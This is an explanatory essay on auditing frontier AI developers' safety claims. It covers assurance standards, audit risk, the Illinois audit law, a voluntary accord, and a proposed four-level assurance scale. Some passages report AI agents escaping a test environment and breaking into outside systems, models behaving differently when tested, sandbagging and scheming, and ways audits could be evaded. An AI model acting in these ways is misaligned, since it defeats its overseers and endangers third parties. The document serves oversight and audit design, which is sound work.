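# What independent audits can certify about AI system safety, and how auditors rely on developers' own estimates

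## What an audit is and what an auditor's conclusion means

In an independent audit of AI safety, outsiders gather evidence about an AI company's safety claims or practices and report a conclusion to people who must decide how far to trust the company. The audits discussed here are of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify these developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. The practice is new, and most of its vocabulary comes from accountants, who have long had to work out what an outsider can responsibly conclude about a company's own figures.

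Suppose auditors spend three months at a developer. They read its safety policies, interview staff, rerun some of its tests and go through a few hundred monitoring logs, and they find nothing seriously wrong. Under the accountants' standards, they still could not responsibly write "this company's AI is safe", the sentence many readers would like, for reasons that have little to do with how hard they worked. They could write a narrower conclusion. How narrow depends on what they examined, what they measured it against and how much evidence they got.

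Two international standards supply most of the rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance engagements, in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion on a stated matter for people who rely on it. The standard applies to matters other than past financial figures, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law, and it would cover an engagement on AI safety. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, or ISA 200, governs audits of financial statements. It contains a fuller account of how audits go wrong, though it would not apply to an AI developer's safety claims. Both standards have later editions, including the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) and HKICPA's *Hong Kong Standard on Auditing 200* (2023).

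### The parties, the matter and the criteria

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The company is responsible for what is being examined, the auditor gathers the evidence, and the intended users read the report and act on it. For a frontier developer, the users might be a regulator, an insurer or a hospital considering buying the product. The IAASB allows the company to be one of the users but never the only one. It also bars the auditor from being a user or commissioning the work, though the company may commission it. Almost anyone could read a published report on a widely used AI model, and in such cases the auditor may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests.

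The IAASB distinguishes between the thing an auditor examines and the account someone gives of it. For example, a factory owner's greenhouse gas statement is an account of the factory's emissions. For an AI developer, the thing might be the filters meant to stop a model from helping to make a weapon, and the account might be a published claim that these filters block nearly all such requests. In an attestation engagement, the company produces the account and the auditor checks it, while in a direct engagement the auditor also does the measuring. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do some of both.

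Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor measures the matter. The IAASB requires them to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would get reasonably consistent results. "The model should behave responsibly" fails at least the reliability requirement, since two competent auditors could read the same transcripts and disagree. The choice of criteria can also change the result. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm might measure by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases. A developer could measure its defences against misuse by the share of test attacks that its filters block or by how quickly its staff ban abusive accounts, and it could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

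An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable cannot solve the problem by offering a lower level of assurance, because criteria that are unsuitable at one level are unsuitable at the other. The auditor can, however, give an opinion on only the part of the matter that has suitable criteria and state that the report does not cover the rest. Much of what an AI auditor could honestly offer today is probably this kind of partial opinion.

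IFAC warns in ISA 200 that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Ten thousand logs picked by the developer's staff could be weaker evidence than two hundred picked by the auditor. Auditors inspect records, watch procedures, redo calculations, repeat tests and ask questions. They also request a written representation, a formal statement by management that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the company withholds something important and the auditor can find no substitute, the IAASB leaves the auditor three options: qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

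Finally, materiality is the size of error or deviation that would change the decisions of those who rely on the report. Financial auditors can measure much of this in money, but safety claims have no common unit, so the auditor has to consider what the error is about. One bad answer in ten thousand may be immaterial to a claim about polite customer service but decisive for a claim about nerve agents. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law but not the tenth. Whether it complied "as a whole" depends on how important the tenth provision is. The threshold is the same at both levels of assurance because it depends on what readers need.

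### Reasonable and limited assurance

Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion. The IAASB offers this model wording: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence, based on less work. The auditor might examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, and do little or no testing of controls (the procedures and safeguards a company uses to prevent, detect or correct a failure). The conclusion then takes a negative form, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer has not complied, in all material respects, with its published safety policy."

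The two sentences sound alike to a casual reader, but they commit the auditor to very different things. An auditor can truthfully write the negative one after examining rather little evidence, so the IAASB requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Limited assurance ranges widely, from just above a trivial increase in the reader's confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB adds that where a wrong conclusion would have very serious consequences for users, reasonable assurance may be the only kind worth having. That seems to describe claims about catastrophic risk from AI fairly well, but those are also the claims for which evidence is hardest to get. An auditor who sets out to give reasonable assurance is also not allowed to switch to limited assurance because there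 is too little evidence.

An auditor who finds a serious problem modifies the conclusion. A qualified conclusion gives the usual opinion "except for" a stated matter. An adverse conclusion means that the auditor found the company's statement materially wrong, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

The standards describe reasonable assurance as "high but not absolute" and attach no number to it. The IAASB's view is that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, and it leaves the level to professional judgment. Auditors and textbooks often use 95% by convention, but readers should not interpret "reasonable assurance" in a report on an AI developer as a 95% chance of anything in particular.

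### The audit risk model

The convention is still useful for seeing how an auditor decides how much testing to do. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on a statement that contains a material error. IFAC mentions in ISA 200 that some auditors use a mathematical model of its components, and the audit guide Ciferi sets out the usual form:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

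Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises before anyone at the company checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls then fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it as well. The auditor can only assess the first two, which belong to the company, but can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

Take a target of 5% for audit risk. The auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk and sets it at 1.0, and judges that the company's controls would catch half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Then:

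detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10

The auditor may miss at most 10% of the material errors that get past the company. If the auditor doesn't rely on the company's controls at all, control risk is 1.0 and the auditor may miss at most 5%. If control risk is 0.2, the auditor may miss up to 25% and can test much less. Because good controls reduce the testing required, the IAASB requires an auditor who relies on them in a reasonable assurance engagement to obtain evidence that they actually operate.

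The 5% is a share of all engagements, so the chance that a given clean opinion is wrong is higher. In a hundred engagements like the first example, a material error would get past the company in fifty, and the auditors would catch forty-five and miss five. If they never raised a false alarm, they would issue fifty-five clean opinions, of which five would be wrong. A clean opinion would therefore have about a 9% chance of being wrong, even though the auditors hit their 5% target exactly. These figures describe the risk of error in the company's statement, not the chance that the AI system will hurt anyone. A developer could publish an alarming estimate of the danger from its own model, and an auditor could find that statement accurate.

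The model's inputs are risk assessments, which IFAC treats as matters of judgment that cannot be measured precisely. An auditor of ordinary accounts can at least draw on earlier audits and many comparable companies. Frontier developers are few and their claims are of new kinds, so it is hard to justify a control risk of 0.5 rather than 0.8. A cautious auditor would probably begin at 1.0. The model also fits some engagements badly. The IAASB notes that control risk is less useful when the engagement examines the effectiveness of a control, as an audit of a developer's misuse filters does.

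### Four things an auditor might give an opinion on

The audit team at the imaginary developer could give an opinion on whether a statement by the company is accurate, whether the company complied with a rule, whether its controls work, or whether the system is safe. Each of these is usually harder to judge than the one before.

Suppose the developer has published a risk report, a document in which it argues how large the risks from its models are. In the report, it claims that staff gave the model a set of tasks relevant to biological weapons before release, and that the model failed 90% of them. This claim is about a past event that left records, so the auditors can get quite close to certainty about it. They can find the test files, confirm that staff tested the version the company released, recount the failures and rerun a portion of the tests.

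Suppose a rule requires such tests before every release. To give an opinion on compliance, the auditors need accurate records of the tests that took place. They also need to know about any untested releases, which may have left no records. And they have to interpret the rule, for example by deciding whether a small update counts as a release, or whether giving the model to the company's own engineers does. IFAC lists breaches of law among the matters where the inherent limits of an audit most affect an auditor's ability to find errors.

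A company can comply with a rule and still have a control that does not work. For example, it may run its tests on schedule but make them too easy, or managers may override a bad result. So an opinion on controls has to cover whether the design would stop a dangerous release, whether the company put that design into practice, and whether people followed it throughout the audit period. Evidence about a period is generally harder to obtain than evidence about a single date. A clean record may also mean only that the control was never seriously tested. A filter may have stopped every attack in the logs only because no skilled attacker tried to get past it. Even a favourable opinion ordinarily covers nothing after the period ends, since under the IAASB's standard the auditor gives no conclusion on whether a process will keep working. Brundage and colleagues think that changes to AI models, to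 the software around them and to user behaviour could make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

To conclude that the system is safe, the auditors would also have to know that the controls cover every serious way the system could cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of, and that they will still do so when strangers use the system for their own purposes. They would need criteria for "safe" that different auditors could apply with consistent results, and no one has supplied these for frontier AI in general. Financial auditors do not draw an equivalent conclusion about companies. IFAC states that a clean opinion on a company's accounts gives no assurance that the company will survive.

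This ordering does not always hold. The first two opinions are easier when the statement and the rule are about specific things that people did. But if the company's statement is "our model poses no serious risk", an opinion on its accuracy is an opinion on safety. So is an opinion on compliance with a rule that simply orders the developer to keep its systems safe.

Auditors sometimes examine statements about the future. In the IAASB's sample opinion on a financial forecast, the auditor concludes that the company prepared the forecast properly according to stated criteria, but does not vouch that it will come true. An auditor might similarly give an opinion on how a developer's staff arrived at their own estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

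### Audits and model evaluations

A model evaluation tests what a model can or will do, for instance by setting it hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An audit gathers evidence, which may include such test results, to give other people a conclusion about a stated matter, measured against stated criteria.

Developers have had much more outside evaluation of their models than assurance about how their companies manage risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes outside evaluations by METR (dangerous capabilities), Apollo Research (scheming and deception) and Irregular (offensive hacking), as well as security certifications. It reports little evidence that anyone was giving assurance on company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. The gap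 matters because a model can do well in every evaluation and still be stolen, since safeguards inside a model don't protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company's risk from one component tested in isolation. They also point out that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. An auditor would need to find out both before using an evaluation as evidence.

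## The view that a developer's controls can be audited under existing standards

Many accountants and professional assessors think that most of the rules for auditing an AI developer already exist. Their profession has spent decades working out how an auditor can show competence and independence, how to set the scope of an audit, and who should check the auditor's own work. In their view, these rules carry over to AI, but AI lacks agreed criteria to audit against. In CalCPA's *Building Confidence in Sustainability Reporting and AI Systems* (2026), California's association of certified public accountants points to the licensing, ethics rules, professional standards, quality controls and regulatory oversight that its members already work under.

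Avani Desai and Shea Brown have made the case in more detail. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that provides accredited AI assurance. Brown writes for BABL AI, an AI auditing firm that offers a certification for auditors. Both firms would gain if governments sent AI developers to assessors like them, and so would accountants generally. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* describes AI assurance as a service that many accounting firms are exploring now and will deliver in the future. These interests are a reason to read the writers' claims with caution, particularly their reports of their own successes.

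*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article for Fortune, describes a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls and receives a favourable report. If the same firm helped to design those controls, it has assessed its own work. If major risks fell outside the scope, customers may mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. A developer might also dispute a serious finding or press the assessor to narrow the scope. The profession's familiar remedies apply whether the assessor is examining a payroll or a language model. Assessors should disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

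Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the logic of an audit lies in how a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion relate to each other, whatever the claim is about. ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, already sets out that relationship. Brown agrees that AI systems are dynamic and complex in ways that balance sheets aren't, which is the usual objection, but he thinks the same logic applies to both. He worries that people new to the field will spend years reinventing this framework and produce a worse one.

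Brown also has a precedent in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits that cover the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission's method for these audits uses ISAE 3000 as its benchmark and requires reasonable assurance. By Brown's account, the large accounting firms were good at checking procedures, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its stated policies. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because almost no criteria existed for doing so. Each firm had to develop its own criteria from the text of the law and its own judgment of what was good enough.

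Brown concludes that the framework worked and only the criteria were missing. He is not neutral, because BABL AI lobbied for this design, but his account of the weakness goes against his own interest and is probably right. A sceptic could still argue that the framework worked where the task was easy. The precedent is good evidence that accountants can audit a large technology company's procedures, but much weaker evidence that they can audit a model's behaviour, which Brown thinks is what most people in the debate want.

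### Finding suitable criteria

Besides setting tests for suitable criteria, ISAE 3000 distinguishes established criteria from specifically developed ones, a distinction Brown considers important for AI. Established criteria, such as international accounting standards, come from recognised bodies, and auditors may presume that they are suitable. Specifically developed criteria are written for the engagement at hand, and the auditor has to determine whether they are suitable. Most criteria for AI systems are still specifically developed.

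He gives the example of a hiring algorithm. No one can audit the claim that it is "fair", but an auditor can check whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. Similarly, no one can audit the claim that a frontier model "resists misuse". The developer could claim instead that testers who knew how the model's filters worked spent two weeks on 500 requests for help with listed chemical weapons, and that they got usable help no more than twice. Two auditors would probably count the successes in much the same way, so the claim does well on reliability. Its relevance is harder to judge, because real attackers may have more than two weeks, and someone had to decide that two successes were acceptable and three were not.

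Brown names two further gaps. The first is that auditors have no settled guidance on how many of a model's outputs are enough to examine, or on what counts as a material misstatement when outputs normally vary between runs. The second is that the firms that can test a model often lack training in assurance, while accountants often can't do the testing. Desai agrees that an audit needs both kinds of people.

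EY (2025), announcing a paper on AI assessments, described three types: governance assessments of a company's internal structures, conformity assessments against laws and standards, and performance assessments of the system itself against set metrics. Existing auditing rules seem to fit the first two fairly well. Criteria are missing mostly for performance assessments.

### Design, operation and forty signed reports

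Auditors assess a control's design and operation separately, because a control can pass one test and fail the other. A control is well designed if following it would prevent or catch the failure it is there for. It operates effectively if people with the right authority and skill followed it throughout the period under review. Under a US auditing standard reproduced by Justia (2010), control risk depends on both.

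Suppose a developer requires a signed red-team report before it releases any model. A red team is a group of people who attack a model to find out how it could cause harm. The developer made 40 releases during the year, and the auditor decides to inspect all of them.

The auditor first has to establish that there were 40 releases. If the list came from the safety team, it contains only the releases that team knew about, so the auditor compares it with a record that other staff keep, such as the log of models going live on the company's servers. For each release, the auditor then checks that a report exists, that it covers the version the company shipped, and that someone with the authority to sign it did so before the release.

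If everything is in order, the auditor can give a positive opinion that the developer complied, in all material respects, with its rule on signed red-team reports from January to December. The auditor examined the whole population, so there is no sampling risk, which is the chance that a sample would lead to a different conclusion. This is about as strong as an audit conclusion gets, though staff could still have backdated a signature or kept a release out of both records.

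If one report had been missing, the compliance rate would have been 97.5%, but that figure doesn't reflect how much the missing report mattered. The deviation may be immaterial if the report was for a minor update that corrected some formatting, or it may be the most important finding in the audit if the report was for the company's most capable model yet.

The 40 signatures could reflect perfect compliance even if the red team had only one afternoon per model. The team could also have found an easy way to extract weapons instructions, and a manager could have signed the report anyway, because the rule requires a report but not a good result. Inspecting more signatures cannot reveal this weakness, because it is in the design of the rule.

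The developer could improve the design by requiring its head of safety to read each report and block the release if a serious problem remains. To test whether this control operates, the auditor would then have to check that the head of safety really reviewed the reports. In guidance on financial controls, the Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Asking managers about the review is not enough, so auditors have to examine the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate problems, the information the reviewer had, and the reviewer's competence and authority.

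For the 40 releases, the auditor might pick the reports with the worst findings and trace each one to a fix and a new test. The auditor would also want to know whether the head of safety ever refused to sign, because 40 approvals without a query could mean either that the models were excellent or that the review was a formality.

Financial auditors have had rules on controls for decades but have not reliably followed them. *AS 2201* (2007), issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator for the auditors of listed companies, sets rules for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting. The PCAOB (2013) later issued an alert because its inspectors had frequently found significant deficiencies in such audits. The alert covered several topics, including how auditors test management reviews.

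Even a careful review by the head of safety depends on the quality of the red-teaming it draws on. To give an opinion on whether the red-teaming was adequate, the auditor would need criteria, which might include a minimum number of hours, testers from outside the product team, and a list of the kinds of harm to cover. The auditor could verify from records that these criteria were met, but could not use the records to answer the technical question of whether a team that meets them would find what a determined attacker finds. The auditor could bring in a second team to attack a few of the 40 models again. If the second team quickly finds serious flaws that the first one missed, that is strong evidence that the testing was inadequate. If it finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the testing was adequate, because the two teams may share the same blind spots.

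### What Illinois asks of the auditor

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of this general kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after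 it first qualifies, whichever is later, each company must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for them. The auditor must set out the method, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

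The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. But it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect real secrets, but they could make it harder for others to review the auditor's work later, and the profession takes particular pride in such quality review. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can ask to see the report itself, but the developer may redact that version too.

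The text of the audit requirement refers only to the section that contains the framework and audit duties, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and lawyers writing for Cooley describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act. A separate section requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, so on a literal reading the auditor need not check whether they did. However, a later provision on equivalent federal laws seems to assume that audits cover incident reporting, so the drafters may have intended a broader audit than the text requires.

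The audit may cover more than it first appears to, because the same section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore have to consider whether the developer's public claims about that risk are true, which comes close to giving an opinion on safety. The Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor could probably concentrate on how staff arrived at a claim and what evidence they had.

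The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or "internal controls" in the Act. The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to refer to standards for audits of financial statements. The American attestation standards, which Brown considers equivalent in substance to ISAE 3000, would fit better, but the Act does not mention them. It also does not specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance, a choice the European Commission did make for online platforms. Two auditors could therefore both satisfy the Act even if one did several times as much work as the other.

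CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the work. The final text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The amendments addressed Curran's complaint fairly well but did much less about Linero's, since the quality of an auditor's judgment depends partly on having something definite to judge against.

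### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. First, internal controls monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep the models from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team makes sure that these controls work. Third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and oversees any repairs.

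"Operating as intended" seems to cover the auditor's question about a control's operation but not the question about its design. On this reading, a filter that a company intends to block only crude requests is operating as intended if it does that. But the companies also committed to ensuring that their models do not hack into other systems, so the phrase could also mean that a control operates as intended only if the models don't do so. An auditor who read it that way would have to judge results as well as procedures, and would need criteria for doing so. The wording allows either reading, and a company that wanted a modest audit could choose the first.

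The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The third layer allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company might satisfy it by having a laboratory test its models, without an assurance opinion. The companies agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

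### Companies that write their own criteria

Critics of this approach can point out that a company may comply fully with a weak framework it wrote itself. The Illinois law is open to this objection because it lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and, for most of the ten matters a framework must address, requires them only to describe their approach.

Suppose one developer promises two days of red-teaming before each release and always delivers it, while another promises six weeks of red-teaming by outside experts but stops after four weeks on one release. The first gets a clean audit report. The second is reported for a material deviation and may be fined, since the Illinois General Assembly's Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation of its own framework and $3 million for each later one. Someone who compared the two reports without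 reading the frameworks would probably conclude that the first developer was more careful. Developers also have a reason to promise less, since that is the easiest way to avoid a violation.

The profession's first reply is that auditors don't have to accept whatever criteria they are given. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable, and a framework that ignores an obvious danger is neither complete nor neutral. This reply works well when the benchmark is the company's framework, but less well in Illinois, where the auditor reports on compliance with a statute. Auditors may presume that established criteria such as laws are suitable, and a developer complies with this one if it has a framework on the listed matters and follows it. A bold auditor might still criticise the framework in the required assessment of internal controls, but the Act doesn't clearly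 require this.

The second reply is that the audit is only meant to check what outsiders cannot see, which is whether a company keeps its promises. Researchers, journalists and customers can read the framework itself and complain if it is weak, because developers must publish it and justify any material change within 30 days. A demanding framework that nobody follows may be worse than a modest one that people do follow, because it misleads everyone who relies on it. This reply seems right, and it is the best case for auditing controls now rather than waiting for perfect criteria. But it depends on readers looking at the framework alongside the audit report, and on somebody having the power to demand a better framework if the current one is poor.

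Brown eventually wants people outside the audited company to write the criteria, as in accounting, where a company cannot choose its own definition of profit. He admits that the supply of such criteria is "not there yet" for technical claims about AI. The meetings planned under the Accord could produce some. Standards shared by all six signatories would make it harder for one company to undercut the others, though the six could still agree on weak ones.

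## The view that auditors need deep access and should state how much assurance they reach

Good criteria help an auditor only if the auditor can see the evidence. Many professional testers of AI models regard access to evidence as the larger problem, since developers decide what outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues set out this view most fully in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the whole company, rely on non-public evidence, and state how strong their conclusion is on a four-level scale.

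Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that test AI models and would get more work and better access if developers accepted the proposal. All three have since signed agreements with OpenAI, and the terms they obtained are a fair test of how much of the proposal a developer will accept.

### Why auditors should look at the whole company

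In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An auditor who tested ChatGPT that June might have correctly reported that it refused to help with hacking. Anyone who took this as a finding about OpenAI as a whole would have been badly misled, because the danger came from models running inside the company.

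This is an abstraction error, and Brundage and colleagues describe four ways it can happen. The Hugging Face case is closest to what they call portfolio blindness, in which auditors examine the best-known product and overlook others, such as internal tools with wider permissions. An audit can also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or adds a tool. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with it when other software breaks the task into many steps. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that hold the model's weights exposed.

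To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to examine the models, the software around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. Hardware matters because large training runs use so much computing power that usage records can reveal a model the company hasn't mentioned. Governance affects how far the auditor should trust everything else, since a safety document is weaker evidence if its author was under pressure to approve a release.

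All of this requires more than black-box access, in which outsiders send a model prompts and read its answers. Those answers can be misleading because models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Apollo and OpenAI found in research described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The answers also don't reveal how the model produced them. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, but only someone with the training data and logs could tell whether its developer had trained it to do well on that test.

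### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each adding to the access auditors have at the level below. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
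| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable in January 2026 |
| 2: moderate assurance | Months, at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
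| 3: high assurance | Several years | The full internals of every model; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of physical sites | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, do some red-teaming, read what the company gives them and interview a few key people. They mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. The sample conclusion for this level says that in three weeks of testing the auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." Auditors at this level could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, a gap between written policy and daily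 practice, or anything the company chose to hide. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first audits at this level.

Evaluators' actual conclusions are sometimes bolder and sometimes more cautious than this sample wording. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its findings on individual models. In December 2025, Apollo concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). In February 2026, it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which an accountant would call a disclaimer.

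At level 2, the auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, remove the safeguards and attack the model at length. They look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, and they check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. They also read release checklists and ask staff whether anyone follows them. They might report that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release rule for this model. This work should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving them, so they would probably miss a secret training run or a careful fraud.

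At Level 3, everything the company does is in scope. Several accredited audit organisations, paid by someone other than the company, watch major decisions as managers make them and track how the company uses its computing power. They could state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. They rely very little on what the company tells them, but they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Collusion among several parties, or hardware tampered with before it reached the company, could defeat the audit.

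Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other. Fully independent teams verify the same facts, inspectors arrive unannounced, and engineers destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. The auditors could then confirm that a company had kept to an agreed limit on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to evade it. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that nobody has thought of and an undiscovered flaw in well-studied cryptography.

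They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### How the scale compares with the accountants' two levels

Only level 1 shares a name with one of the accountants' levels. Its model conclusion is also worded negatively, like that of a limited assurance report, and some standards in other fields would not count the work as an audit. Brundage and colleagues do not equate any of their levels with reasonable assurance. Level 2 has the positive wording, but it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, while reasonable assurance in a financial audit is supposed to cover material misstatements from fraud as well as mistakes. Reasonable assurance is "high but not absolute", which sounds more like level 3. Level 4 has no counterpart in accounting, and its idea of very high assurance comes from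 the verification of arms control treaties.

The two scales also measure different things. An accountant's level describes the evidence behind one conclusion, so auditors can reach reasonable assurance on a narrow conclusion fairly quickly. For example, auditors with the test files might need only a few weeks to confirm that a model failed 90% of a set of weapons tasks. On the four-level scale, the same engagement would probably count as level 1 or 2, because the levels rise with both the strength of the evidence and the share of the company the auditors have examined. A reader who learns only that an audit reached level 2 can't tell whether the auditors had modest evidence or examined little of the company. The level is therefore hard to interpret without the scope and conclusion, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state all three.

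### One claim at four levels

A developer might claim that a small model "cannot give meaningful help with a novel cyberattack." Few people would believe this of the strongest models after the Hugging Face incident. The auditor first needs criteria for "meaningful" and "novel". The auditor and developer might agree that the model gives meaningful help if at least one of ten programmers with no hacking experience, each working with it for two weeks, breaks into a test system through a flaw that nobody has published.

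At level 1, the auditor could write: "In three weeks of testing through the developer's interface, with its filters off, none of our ten programmers broke in. We relied on the developer's statement that it will release the version we tested."

At level 2, the auditor could write, "We ran the trial and also repeated a sample of the developer's own hacking tests, with similar results. We found no sign that the model deliberately underperformed, and we confirmed that the public uses the version we tested. We did not examine the developer's other models."

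At level 3, the auditor could say, "We applied this trial to every model above the agreed size that the developer trained or used this year, and none gave meaningful help. Our monitoring continues, and we will withdraw this conclusion if a material change makes it unreliable."

At level 4, the auditor could add: "We would have detected any serious attempt by the developer to hide another model from us or to substitute a weaker one."

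None of these is the original claim, because "cannot" covers every attacker and every method, and the auditor has tried only some of them. Moving up from level 2 mostly reduces the chance that the company misled the auditor. It does less to reduce the chance that a cleverer attacker would get more out of the model than ten programmers did. Deeper access helps somewhat with this too, since auditors who can retrain a model may find abilities that prompts alone don't bring out. But Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit could miss weaknesses that nobody in the industry has discovered yet.

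### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Auditors can get deep access by working inside the company and seeing roughly what its employees see, or more. Brundage and colleagues point out that US regulators already do this at the most important financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such "embedded evaluators", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would do the same.

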